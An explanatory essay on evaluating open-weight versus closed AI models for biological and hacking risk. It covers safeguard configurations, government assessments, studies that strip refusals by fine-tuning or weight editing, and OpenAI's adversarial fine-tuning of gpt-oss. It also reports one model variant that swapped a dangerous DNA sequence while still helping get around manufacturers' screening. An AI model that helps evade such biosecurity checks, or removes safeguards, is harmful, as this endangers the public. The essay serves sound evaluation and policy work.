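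Wallace and colleagues' study departs from a matched baseline in two ways. It gave the extra training only to gpt-oss, which would tend to overstate what gpt-oss added, and it used the helpful-only o3 for comparison, which would tend to understate that contribution. Treating the closed model as fully jailbroken is cautious when estimating how much harm that model could do, but it can make the harm added by a new release look smaller.

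OpenAI had already judged that o3 fell below the level of danger it calls High, so a model that mostly scored lower than the helpful-only o3 was probably below that level too. This argument doesn't depend on what else is available, so it is a useful check on the argument about marginal risk.

Such a check is important because the marginal-risk baseline moves. If every developer compares its model with the last one released, each step can look small while the total grows. For example, six releases that each add 4 tasks add 24 altogether. The least careful developer also sets the baseline for all the others. Özcan and colleagues observe that one company can freely publish, after minimal testing, a model of a kind that another considers too dangerous to release. Once it does, the marginal risk of the second company's model falls.

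The alternatives that make up the baseline may also disappear. If attackers currently rely on a jailbroken closed model, its developer can fix the weakness or withdraw the model, but an open-weight release with the same capability stays available. Two models that offer attackers the same help today may therefore differ in how much they add over several years.

Supporters of open release answer that withholding a model rarely prevents harm. Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argued in Hall's article that restricting American developers is unlikely to stop malicious people elsewhere from obtaining comparable capabilities. He also questioned leaving the most powerful systems in the hands of a few companies. His first point is an empirical claim about *B*, and it is convincing when a comparable open-weight model already exists. It is less convincing for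 a model that would be the first of its kind, because it then depends on a forecast of what others will release, and even a few months' delay could give defenders time to prepare.

The marginal-risk argument is therefore sound in principle but hard to apply, because it requires worst-case tests of the new model and every open-weight alternative, and a realistic estimate of what attackers can get from closed services. A developer that also sets a fixed limit on absolute capability can avoid passing a dangerous level through a series of small increases.

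### What the EU Code of Practice requires

The European Union's AI Act imposes extra duties on providers of the most advanced general-purpose models, and signing the Code of Practice is one way to meet them. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The experts who led the drafting assumed that the rules would apply to only about five to 15 providers, according to their statement published with the Future of Life Institute's online edition of the text, *Safety & Security Chapter*. Open-weight models are not exempt from the Code. Özcan and colleagues note that it encourages their developers to concentrate on safeguards and documentation before release, because monitoring afterwards is so difficult.

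The Code requires both kinds of measurement. When developers assess risk, "model" generally covers all the versions that contribute to the risk, including the most advanced ones, versions of these with few or no safeguards, and versions in wide use. But when developers compare different models, "model" means a single version, so a company that follows the Code can't switch between a safeguarded and an unsafeguarded version within one comparison.

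Its rules on elicitation also cover both cases. Developers must at least match the skill of the misusers in each risk scenario, which means worst-case testing against a realistic attacker rather than the most powerful one imaginable. They must also match the context in which they expect people to use the model, including its tools, which means testing something close to the deployed case. Developers must also test their safeguards against attacks such as jailbreaks and hostile fine-tuning, to the extent that their release decision depends on those safeguards.

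Evaluation teams should get access, where appropriate, to the model versions with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only version if one exists. They should also have enough engineering support to find and fix refusals that artificially lower capability estimates. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Outside evaluators get the same kind of access, but a developer may go without outside evaluators if it searches early and still can't find qualified ones, or if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed.

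That exception is a limited form of the marginal-risk argument. The new model must score no more than negligibly higher than a reference model on relevant benchmarks, and must not introduce a materially different way of causing harm. It must also have no known differences, in its safeguards or otherwise, that could materially raise the risk. An open-weight model could match a closed reference model on every benchmark and still not qualify, because its users can remove safeguards that the closed model keeps.

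The rules for choosing a reference model also reduce the danger that many small steps add up. A reference model must either have been on the market before the Code appeared or have completed the full risk assessment itself, so a model that skipped parts of that assessment because it was similar to another seems not to qualify. The developer must also know enough about the reference model's design, capabilities and safeguards. The Code presumes this knowledge only for the developer's own models and for models the developer can examine fully, including their weights. A score from a competitor's public service would be weak evidence by comparison.

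These provisions don't guarantee a fair comparison between two companies' models. Each developer gives access to the evaluators who assess its own model, and the provisions don't entitle an independent researcher to borrow helpful-only versions from several developers and compare them. The Code makes it more likely that these versions exist, but an outsider may still have to compare whatever is publicly available.

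### Mistral's complaint about a safety index

Mistral, a French company known for its open-weight models, objects to how the AI Safety Index, a prominent ranking, treats developers like itself. The index comes from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against catastrophic risks from AI. Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators for the edition described in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. Anthropic came first with a C+, while Mistral, DeepSeek and xAI failed.

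Mistral told Axios that the approach penalises open-source efforts. It argued that businesses using its models decide how to train and deploy them and can add the safety controls their context requires. It also said that it is a risk in itself for a handful of companies to decide in private what is safe for everyone, and that open models under independent scrutiny are the check on that risk.

The complaint has merit if an index gives higher scores for safeguards that only the operator of a service can provide. Even a responsible developer can't ban someone who runs its published weights privately. For a company choosing a model, the controls it will add may matter more than those in the download, so an index that considers only the developer's controls could mislead it.

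The argument is much weaker as an answer to concerns about misuse. A bank that downloads a Mistral model will probably add controls, but someone planning an attack will not, and both have the same file. Any developer can also do much of what a safety index can measure. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute compared the practices of eight companies, not including Mistral, with the requirements of the EU Code. Its *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) covers how hard companies tried to bring out their models' abilities, and its *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) covers external testing before release. A developer of open-weight models can do both. According to Özcan and colleagues, Mistral has reportedly committed to the Code.

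The grades can't show how much openness lowered Mistral's score. The reviewers relied largely on public policies, research and disclosures, along with a survey of the companies. None of the three companies that failed had answered the survey, so a low grade may partly reflect how little a company disclosed. The index also grades companies' practices, not what their models can do. Mistral's complaint supports judging open-weight models partly by the controls their users add, but it isn't a reason to leave refusals on when testing what an attacker could get from such a model.

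### Company frameworks and American guidance

The large developers also have safety frameworks that describe which capabilities would call for stronger protection. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as Wallace and colleagues quote it, sets the High level in biology at "meaningful counterfactual uplift to novice actors" in creating known biological threats. "Counterfactual" means compared with what the novices could have done otherwise, so the threshold already includes the marginal-risk argument. Although the threshold concerns novices, experts can still prepare the model for the test, because novices can download a version that an expert has modified.

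A High capability level doesn't by itself rule out release. Wallace and colleagues explain that OpenAI also considers how an attack might unfold and which safeguards are available. A company that runs a model as a service can keep a dangerous capability behind classifiers and account checks, but it can't count on those protections after publishing the weights. The same worst-case score may therefore justify releasing a model as a closed service but withholding its weights.

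These commitments are voluntary, and the companies can rewrite them. Reviewers for the AI Safety Index concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause development if their systems approached specified danger thresholds, Axios reported. Anyone comparing models against a company's threshold should therefore state which version of the framework they used.

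In the United States, NIST can publish guidelines for testing models but cannot make them binding. Just Security argues that they could gain force indirectly, as a NIST standard for protecting sensitive government information did when it became a condition of defence contracts. It proposes one set of standards for all models, open or closed, American or foreign, covering, for example, resistance to jailbreaks and prompt injection (instructions an attacker hides in material the model reads).

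A single standard would make results easier to compare, but the same test can mean different things for open and closed models. Resistance to jailbreaks is a real barrier to misuse of a closed model. In an open-weight model, it protects a business running the model against jailbreaks by its customers, but does little to stop an attacker who can retrain the weights. Resistance to prompt injection is useful in both types because the person running the model wants to keep it. A common standard could reasonably assess user safety by testing both types as released, but to assess misuse it would also need to test open models with their refusals removed.

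### Whether the US testing framework covers open models

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, that directed agencies to set up a classified process for measuring the advanced hacking abilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Agencies also had to design a voluntary framework through which developers could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. The order rules out mandatory licensing, and its text does not distinguish between open and closed models.

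The White House framework for testing AI models apparently excludes open models. Officials showed it to technology companies in early August, and Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reported that it defined a covered model as closed-source, with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also cited people familiar with the policy who said it would not apply to open-weight models. That may have changed, because on 13 August PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) described reports that the White House was preparing to include them. The administration had still not published the framework by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so outsiders could not check whether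 it covered them.

It is also unclear which configuration the government tests. Axios reported that officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible instead of early versions. This could mean a fully trained model without classifiers, or one with every public safeguard in place. The process is meant to measure advanced hacking abilities, and testers who received a fully safeguarded model might conclude that it fell short of the threshold even though it would meet the threshold without safeguards.

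Leaving out open-weight models would exempt the releases for which testing beforehand matters most, since nobody can withdraw the weights if a problem appears later. One reasonable defence of the exemption starts from the point, noted by Dahlkamp and colleagues, that open models did not yet match the most advanced American ones. Officials could therefore use tests without safeguards on the best closed models as a warning of abilities that open models could be expected to reach later. But they would not learn which open-weight model was about to reach that level, or how much further an attacker could take it with extra training, and the warning becomes less useful as the lag between closed and open models shrinks.

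## Setting up the closed model

The developer of a closed model decides which forms of it exist and who may test them. Four forms matter for comparisons, the three configurations described earlier and the training snapshot:

| Form | What a test of it measures | Who can get it | Refusals that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public service | What ordinary customers get | Anyone with an account | All of them, from classifiers and refusal training |
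| Classifiers off | What the weights do with refusal training in place | Government institutes, some outside testers and, in part, vetted customers | Those that come from refusal training |
| Helpful-only | What the weights can do | The developer's staff and a few outside testers | Few, but not always none |
| Training snapshot | What an unfinished model can do | The developer's staff and a few outside testers | Depends on the snapshot |

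A training snapshot is a copy of the model that the developer saves partway through training. Some snapshots have had refusal training and others haven't, so a tester needs to know how far training had progressed and which safeguards the snapshot had.

### The public service

The public service is the easiest form of a closed model to get, but often the hardest to test in dangerous subjects. The nonprofit SaferAI compared GLM-5.2 with Anthropic's Opus 4.7. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish its hacking benchmark, while GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or biology tasks. SaferAI still judged GLM-5.2 to be only a few months behind Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 in these subjects, but it made that estimate without full results for Opus 4.7 on the hacking benchmark.

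Testers can also measure the wrong model without noticing. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long tasks for AI agents, Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks and Opus 4.8 took over partway through. The switch appeared in a separate log entry, so testers could not see it in the answer. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a set of abstract reasoning puzzles, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because a data-retention requirement would have exposed its private questions.

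Anthropic's figures for its next release show that safeguards can lower scores even on harmless tasks. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, but Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower on Terminal-Bench, a test of tasks done by typing commands. The blogger paddo (2026) points out in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that the hacking safeguards lowered the score on tasks unrelated to hacking.

The public service can also be more or less safe than its main model alone. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* describes tests of whether Mythos 5 deceives users or cooperates with misuse, and applies the result to Fable 5 because the underlying model is the same. But Fable passes some requests to an older fallback model, which may behave differently. paddo notes that in Anthropic's attack tests of the 5.1 pair, all the successful attacks were against the fallback model.

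Some customers can get a less restricted service. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two verification programmes, one for cybersecurity and one for the life sciences, through which organisations can apply to use Mythos. Both are meant for beneficial uses of the model, so a group that only wants to compare models may not qualify.

A developer's published score may therefore describe a version that few others can test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether models can turn software flaws into working attacks. But Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reported that OpenAI had blocked exploit creation in the released version, so ordinary customers almost certainly couldn't have reproduced the score.

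### The version with classifiers off

With the classifiers off, the number of tasks that a model still declines can vary enormously.

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives the clearest example. SecureBio tests AI models for biological risks, and OpenAI gave it several variants of GPT-6.2 Astra built on the same underlying model. In one test, the model had to get around the checks that DNA manufacturers use to catch dangerous orders. The first variant with classifiers off refused 2.1% of the requests. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant, also with classifiers off, which refused all of them.

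A tester would have measured most of the model's ability at this task with the first variant and none of it with the updated one, and could truthfully have reported in either case that the classifiers were off. To interpret a score from this configuration, readers need to know how many refusals remained.

Even a refusal count can miss part of the effect. In some runs, the first variant departed from the tester's request without refusing it. It replaced the dangerous DNA sequence with a harmless one, then went on helping with ways around the checks.

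The choice of variant mattered much less on SecureBio's virology knowledge test, where the four variants it plotted all scored between about 59% and 62%. SecureBio excludes refused questions from these scores, so they cover only the questions each variant answered.

Mythos 5.1 is also closer to a version with classifiers off than to a helpful-only one. In the system card for the 5.1 pair, Anthropic says that Mythos 5.1 "has no safeguards", but elsewhere describes its safeguards as more permissive than Fable 5.1's. Anthropic also reports that Mythos 5.1 refused malicious coding requests about as often as other recent Claude models. A comparison that used Mythos 5.1 as its helpful-only model could therefore underestimate what the weights can do.

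### Helpful-only versions and training snapshots

Anthropic used helpful-only versions where refusals would have spoiled the test. For Mythos 5.1, these biology and chemistry tests included attempts by experts to plan attacks with the model's help, trials of how much the model helps people, and automated tests on known biological weapons. Several of the reported scores came from an earlier helpful-only snapshot. Anthropic used the final version for the automated tests on novel weapons, which include predicting the properties of biological sequences.

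A helpful-only version taken from an earlier snapshot can lack skills that the released model has, because the developer may improve the model after saving the snapshot. Anthropic described its snapshot as representative of the final model, but outsiders can't check this without access to both.

Removing refusal training doesn't always remove every refusal. The helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 still refused or underperformed on a small fraction of the biology tasks. It may also have been worse than the final model at judging its own plans, which tended to be too optimistic until users challenged them. Anthropic concluded that the leftover refusals didn't significantly affect its findings.

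That conclusion is reasonable for tests in which the model passed a danger threshold despite any refusals. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, above the 0.80 that Anthropic considers notable, and fewer refusals could only have raised those scores. Leftover refusals matter more when two models' scores are close, as on a virology knowledge test where Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 and Mythos 5 scored 0.59.

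Anthropic also tests helpful-only and fully trained versions side by side. For Opus 5, it used the helpful-only version to test whether the model could run an online influence campaign by itself, and found it well below the level needed. The fully trained version kept refusing, so testing that version alone wouldn't have measured the ability.

OpenAI used a helpful-only version of o3 as a baseline when it assessed gpt-oss, and still makes such versions. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers capabilities and safeguards in separate chapters. SecureBio tested a "railfree" variant of GPT-6.2 Astra, which had no biological safeguards in either the weights or the surrounding service. The variant refused none of the DNA-screening requests and scored 69.8%, against 72.8% for the railfree version of the older GPT-6 Astra. With refusals gone from both, the newer model was apparently no better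 at this task.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* defines dangerous capability levels by what models could do "without additional mitigations". Taken literally, this calls for tests without safeguards, but it is unclear whether refusal training counts as a mitigation. When outside evaluators tested Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025, the least restricted version they received had its safety filters disabled, according to a comparison by the Future of Life Institute.

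### CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2

CAISI's July 2026 assessment compared GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, an earlier model in Anthropic's Mythos line. CAISI ran the capability tests with system-level safeguards disabled on these three closed models. Every model kept its refusal training, and CAISI did not test any open-weight model with that training removed.

Two of the benchmarks measure hacking ability. ExploitBench uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes the flaw, then tries to build the most powerful attack it can. It earns credit for up to 16 milestones, from reaching the faulty code to running code of the attacker's choice. CTF-Archive has 285 difficult puzzles in which the solver breaks into a program to find a hidden piece of text.

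The table gives the scores as percentages, with standard errors, alongside scores on three benchmarks from other fields. In PortBench, a model has to rewrite software tools in another programming language, and FrontierScience consists of science olympiad problems.

| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 21.4 ± 0.9 | 38.1 ± 1.1 | 40.7 ± 1.1 | 57.2 ± 1.1 |
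| CTF-Archive | 39.3 ± 2.9 | 48.4 ± 3.0 | 70.5 ± 2.7 | 65.6 ± 2.8 |
| PortBench | 41.7 ± 4.5 | 60.7 ± 4.0 | 78.0 ± 2.6 | 80.1 ± 2.5 |
| FrontierScience | 74.5 ± 3.1 | 79.5 ± 2.9 | 79.0 ± 2.9 | 83.0 ± 2.7 |
| GPQA Diamond | 91.4 ± 2.0 | 90.9 ± 2.0 | 95.5 ± 1.5 | 92.9 ± 1.8 |

GLM-5.2 trailed all three closed models in hacking, but the gap varied by model and test. On CTF-Archive, it was 9 points behind Opus 4.8, a gap only a little over twice its standard error, and 31 points behind GPT-5.5. On ExploitBench, it was 17 points behind Opus 4.8 and 36 behind Mythos Preview.

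The models were much closer in science, and all four scored at least 95% on three mathematics competitions. These tests were probably too easy to separate them. But the gap was large on PortBench and on SWE-bench Verified, where GLM-5.2 scored 75.3% and Mythos Preview scored 89.6%.

CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released in June 2026. Using a statistical model that combines many benchmarks, CAISI estimated that GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, in hacking ability and GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, in overall ability.

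### The joint assessment of Kimi K3

Later in July, CAISI and the UK's AISI published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, which Moonshot had released through its own service. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Moonshot has since published the weights. The institutes again disabled the closed models' system-level safeguards, but they could run only a selection of tests because of how K3 was hosted.

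On ExploitBench, UK AISI / CAISI found that K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution, the most serious outcome in the benchmark, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. The most capable closed models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks. K3's score came entirely from earlier milestones, so the score alone overstates how close its attacks came to those of the closed models.

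The institutes also tested K3 on The Last Ones, a simulated company network with about 20 machines. An attack on it has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average and GLM-5.2 reached step 11, while the most capable American models averaged 28.5.

K3 completed all 32 steps in one of its ten attempts, so the other nine must have averaged about 15 steps. The two most reliable closed models had finished the attack in six and seven of their ten attempts. The simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so K3's success shows only that it can attack small, poorly defended networks on its own once someone has given it a way in.

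GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench in CAISI's assessment and 24% in the joint one. Neither assessment explains the difference. Both used 41 flaws in V8, so the number of tasks can't be the reason. If the joint score had the same standard error as CAISI's, the difference would be about two standard errors, which chance alone would produce roughly one time in twenty. The institutes may also have used different software, limits or numbers of attempts. CAISI allowed 300 messages per task, but the joint assessment doesn't give its ExploitBench settings.

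The discrepancy is small compared with the gap to the closed models, but large enough to distort a comparison between the two open models. K3 leads GLM-5.2 by 8 points in the joint assessment. That lead would grow to nearly 11 points if GLM-5.2's score were taken from CAISI's assessment instead.

### Whether this pairing favours the closed models

Both assessments turned off safeguards on the closed models and left the open models unchanged. Whether this gave the closed models an advantage depends on the refusal training of both the closed and open models.

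The formula for the deployed gap applies here too, except that the closed model now loses only *r* points, to refusal training, instead of *a*. As before, *C* and *O* are the two models' scores without safeguards, and *b* is what refusals cost the open model:

measured gap = (*C* − *O*) − *r* + *b*

Compared with a test in which neither model refuses, the pairing favours the closed model by *b* − *r* points. If the open model rarely refuses, *b* is close to zero, so the pairing favours either neither model or the open one.

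GLM-5.2 appears to fit that description in hacking, since it refused none of the ten exploit-development tasks in CAISI's safeguards test. But ten tasks are too few to rule out occasional refusals. If they were a random sample, a model that refuses 26% of all such tasks would still refuse none of the ten about one time in twenty.

Even at that rate, refusals couldn't explain the whole gap. Suppose GLM-5.2 refused 26% of the ExploitBench tasks and would have done as well on those as on the rest. Removing its refusals would raise its score from 21.4 to about 29. Opus 4.8 would still lead by 9 points and Mythos Preview by 28. The evidence suggests the actual correction is much smaller, probably close to zero.

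PortBench supports this reading. It tests models on rewriting ordinary software, which they have little reason to refuse, yet GLM-5.2 trailed Opus 4.8 by 19 points, compared with 17 on ExploitBench. Refusals therefore aren't necessary to explain a gap of that size.

The closed models' loss, *r*, is harder to estimate. CAISI disabled their system-level safeguards to reduce refusals, but it didn't report how many points they still lost in the capability tests because of refusal training. If they lost more than GLM-5.2 did, CAISI's figures understate the closed models' lead.

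This does not automatically carry over to biology. GPT-6.2 Astra's updated variant refused every DNA-screening request even with its classifiers off, so the same pairing would have made a highly capable closed model look incapable. If an open-weight model refused most biology questions, the comparison would instead understate the open model's capability. For such subjects, an evaluator needs helpful-only versions of both models, or at least a count of each model's refusals.

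The pairing favours the closed models as a measure of what an attacker can use today, because it leaves out their classifiers. But CAISI said it aimed to measure maximal capabilities, and the pairing was a reasonable choice for doing that in hacking.

### What evaluators without special access can conclude

Few outside evaluators get the versions that government institutes use. The Future of Life Institute compared what eight companies had offered outside evaluators by late 2025. OpenAI, xAI and Z.ai had given some of them a helpful-only model or a base model, which has not yet learned to act as an assistant. Anthropic had given the UK institute and Apollo Research, a testing organisation, early snapshots of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The comparison listed no outside testing for Meta, DeepSeek or Alibaba Cloud.

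A rushed test can underestimate a model's capabilities even with every safeguard off, and evaluators who get access often have little time. The longest continuous period that OpenAI had given an outside evaluator before a release was between two and three weeks, or at most 15 working days. The EU Code treats 20 working days as appropriate for most evaluations. In 2026, SecureBio had 15 working days between first receiving GPT-6.2 Astra and delivering its final report, and it received the updated launch candidates only a week before the end of that period.

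The terms of access can also restrict what evaluators publish. OpenAI required evaluators to get its approval before publishing results from pre-release tests. Google staff wrote the reports on its external tests after receiving the evaluators' analyses and data. A reader can't tell from such reports whether the company left out an unfavourable result.

An evaluator who can use only the closed model's public service can still draw some firm conclusions. If the closed model solves a task without help from a replacement, its weights can do that task, so its score on the public service is a minimum for what the weights can do with the same effort. The evaluator can also download the open model and measure it without refusals. If the closed model still scores higher with its safeguards on, it is the more capable of the two on that benchmark, apart from sampling error.

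If the open model wins, the closed model may have lost only because of its safeguards. The evaluator can say that the open model gives an ordinary user more help on the tested tasks, but not that the open model's developer has caught up.

Another option is to test a related skill that doesn't trigger the safeguards. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* compared four closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google this way because versions from before the developers added safeguards weren't available. It used chemistry questions that were relevant to dangerous knowledge but harmless enough to get past the filters.

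CAISI's results give a rough idea of how well such a substitute could work for hacking. PortBench, which involves only ordinary programming, ranks GLM-5.2, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview in the same order as ExploitBench, but the gaps are very different. GPT-5.5 leads Opus 4.8 by 17 points on PortBench and by less than 3 on ExploitBench. The order also changes on CTF-Archive, where GPT-5.5 moves ahead of Mythos Preview. With only four models, this is weak evidence, but it suggests that a harmless substitute can show roughly which model is ahead, though not by how much.

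Evaluators can also take the closed model's score from its developer and measure only the open model. This avoids the refusals but introduces differences in method. CAISI notes that its own scores on SWE-bench Verified tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in instructions, software and token budgets. For example, OpenAI reports a score of 100% for GPT-6 Astra on ExploitBench, while CAISI reports 21.4% for GLM-5.2. The closed model is far ahead, but some of the 79-point gap could come from differences in how the two organisations ran the test.

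## Setting up the open model

Anyone with an open model's weights can modify them to remove its refusals, so testing the model without refusals doesn't require the developer's permission. Choosing which version to test is harder. The options include the file the developer published, copies on hosting services, copies other people have modified, and versions that nobody has made yet but somebody could.

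| Version tested | What it estimates | Whom it stands for |
|---|---|---|
| A host's service | The model plus the host's filters and settings | Customers who can't run the model themselves |
| Released weights on the evaluator's machines | The model with only its own refusal training | A business running its own copy, or a user who changes nothing |
| Refusals removed | What the weights can already do | A skilled developer, or anyone who downloads that developer's copy |
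| Trained further for the domain | What extra training can add | A team with money, data and expertise |

Tse and colleagues sort the people who might exploit an open-weight model into four tiers. Ordinary users don't change the weights, though they may use published jailbreaks. Skilled developers can fine-tune a model on a single server. Professional teams can retrain the whole model and build software around it. Well-resourced actors have data, money and computing power comparable to a model developer's.

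Under the framework, evaluators judge an open-weight model by what the top tier of attackers could get out of it, but may judge a closed model as its provider runs it. This is a form of equal access, with the strongest attacker as the chosen actor. The approach also assumes that the closed model's safeguards hold against that attacker, so evaluators still need an estimate of how often those safeguards fail.

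According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), many users lack the skill or the incentive to remove safeguards, and the concern is highly motivated attackers. Testing the weights as released, with safeguards in place, is a good guide to what those users can do with the model but a poor guide to what the attackers can do.

### Hosted copies

An evaluator who runs the weights, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2, knows that no outside filter is active and can repeat the test a year later on the same file. This isn't always possible. UK AISI / CAISI assessed Kimi K3 after Moonshot had launched the model but before it had published the weights. Forkast reports that the weights followed on 27 July 2026, but K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and few evaluators have the hardware for a model of that size.

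Evaluators who rely on a host need to know its settings. Agarwal (2026), in *Kimi K3 Safety Audit*, tested K3 in two configurations. In one, K3 ran on its developer's service with reasoning on and the provider's filter active. In the other, a third party hosted the official weights with reasoning off and no filter. Both are realistic ways to use K3, but a difference between their results could come from the filter, the reasoning setting or the host's software. To isolate the filter's effect, an evaluator would have to change only the filter.

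Some companies also let customers fine-tune a model that stays on the company's servers. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, by Thinking Machines, the developer of the open-weight Inkling models, describes the company's own fine-tuning service, Tinker, as a stage between ordinary API access and publishing the weights. Customers can misuse a model more if they can train it than if they can only prompt it, but the provider can still watch what they do and cut them off. A test of such a service therefore shouldn't substitute for a test of downloadable weights, even if the model is the same.

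### Removing the refusals

The most systematic measurements of the effects of removing refusals date from July 2025 and cover models that are now old. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) tested Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, in sizes from 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters. They measured how often each model complied with dangerous requests and how many questions it answered correctly on a multiple-choice test of related but harmless knowledge. They multiplied the two to get a rough score for "effective dangerous capabilities". The safety gap is the rise in this score after the safeguards are removed.

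Multiplying makes sense because an attacker gains nothing from either a refusal or a wrong answer. The Combating Terrorism Center at West Point similarly says that confident nonsense gives a would-be attacker no uplift.

The table shows the biology results after one removal method, a short period of further training. The gaps are calculated from the study's rounded figures.

| Model | Correct answers before removal | Compliance before | Compliance after | Safety gap |
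|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 57% | 2% | 58% | 0.32 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 66% | 3% | 70% | 0.45 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73% | 0% | 73% | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82% | 18% | 78% | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 85% | 3% | 80% | 0.65 |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 51% | 74% | 51% | −0.15 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 67% | 75% | 79% | 0.03 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 75% | 43% | 98% | 0.41 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 81% | 20% | 95% | 0.62 |
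| Qwen 2.5 72B | 84% | 21% | 92% | 0.60 |

The gap widens with size in both families, though not at every step. In Llama it roughly doubles between the smallest model and the largest. The 70B model breaks the pattern because it already complied with 18% of the requests, so there was less refusal to remove.

The gap grew with size for different reasons in the two families. The original Llama models refused nearly everything at most sizes, and the gap grew because the larger ones knew more and complied more often once modified. The two smallest Qwen models refused only about a quarter of the requests, while the two largest refused about 80%, so there were many more refusals to remove. Once modified, the 7B Qwen model scored 0.74 for effective dangerous capabilities, close to the 72B model's 0.77. Much of the growth in Qwen's gap therefore reflects stronger refusal training in the larger models,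 and only a little reflects greater danger after removal.

The method of removal also matters. Dombrowski and colleagues also tried editing the weights directly, without training. Every edited model they reported with 7 to 72 billion parameters complied with at least 98% of the biology requests. For the 8B Llama model, this raises the gap from 0.53 to 0.73. An evaluator who tries only one method can underestimate what the model will do, or damage it without noticing.

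Removing refusals barely changed the multiple-choice scores. Llama 3.1 405B answered 85% of the questions correctly both before and after. The questions were harmless, and the scoring used the option the model gave the highest probability, even if its written reply would have been a refusal. On a test like this, an evaluator can compare open models as released and get nearly the same ranking as with refusals removed. But on open-ended requests for dangerous help, refusals can hide almost all of a model's capability.

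Dombrowski and colleagues present their score as a proxy, and it is crude. If a model is worse at dangerous questions than at harmless ones, the score overstates the danger. It also doesn't correct for guessing, so a model that complied with everything and picked among the four options at random would still score 0.25. The study covers only two model families, neither built to resist tampering, so it can't show how wide the gap is in the much larger open models of 2026.

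Removing refusals would probably make little difference to how some of those newer models perform on hacking tasks. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks that SaferAI set it, and K3 helped with exploit development "without pushback", according to a quote in Forkast. Refusals are less predictable in biology. On *RefusalBench*, which tests how models handle biological research prompts, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 refused 91% of the benign prompts, while the closed Grok 4.20 refused 3%. Comparing models as released would therefore measure very little of K2.6's knowledge of biology. An evaluator who saw that refusal rate through a hosted service would also have to run the weights to find out whether the refusals came from the model or the host.

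Before removing refusals, it is worth running a small sample of the real test on the released weights. If the model refuses none of it, the unmodified version is a reasonable approximation of the version with refusals removed.

### Training the model further: the gpt-oss study

Removing refusals shows what a model can already do, but not what a determined team could train it to do. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI examined the effect of such training in August 2025, before the company released gpt-oss, and their study is still the fullest worked example.

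The team assumed an attacker with a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, good infrastructure for reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for better answers) and the ability to collect specialised data. They then played the attacker, using OpenAI's most effective internal methods on gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two models. They first brought its refusals close to 0% without reducing its general ability, then trained separate versions for biology and hacking.

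The biology version learned to search the web while working on specialist problems. The team compared it with a helpful-only version of o3 on four tests, which covered hard-to-find practical knowledge, errors in laboratory protocols, long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat, and troubleshooting of real experiments. It beat o3 by one point on practical knowledge and scored lower on the other three. It beat the human-expert baseline on the long answers, where the released model had scored zero because it refused, but fell short of experts at debugging protocols. On four more tests run with SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average.

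Most of the improvement came from removing the refusals and adding the browser. Evaluators without millions of dollars may therefore be able to come close to the result of the expensive training, at least in biology, by removing refusals from a model like gpt-oss and giving it a good search tool. Scores didn't rise when the team had several copies of the model answer each multiple-choice question and took the most popular answer.

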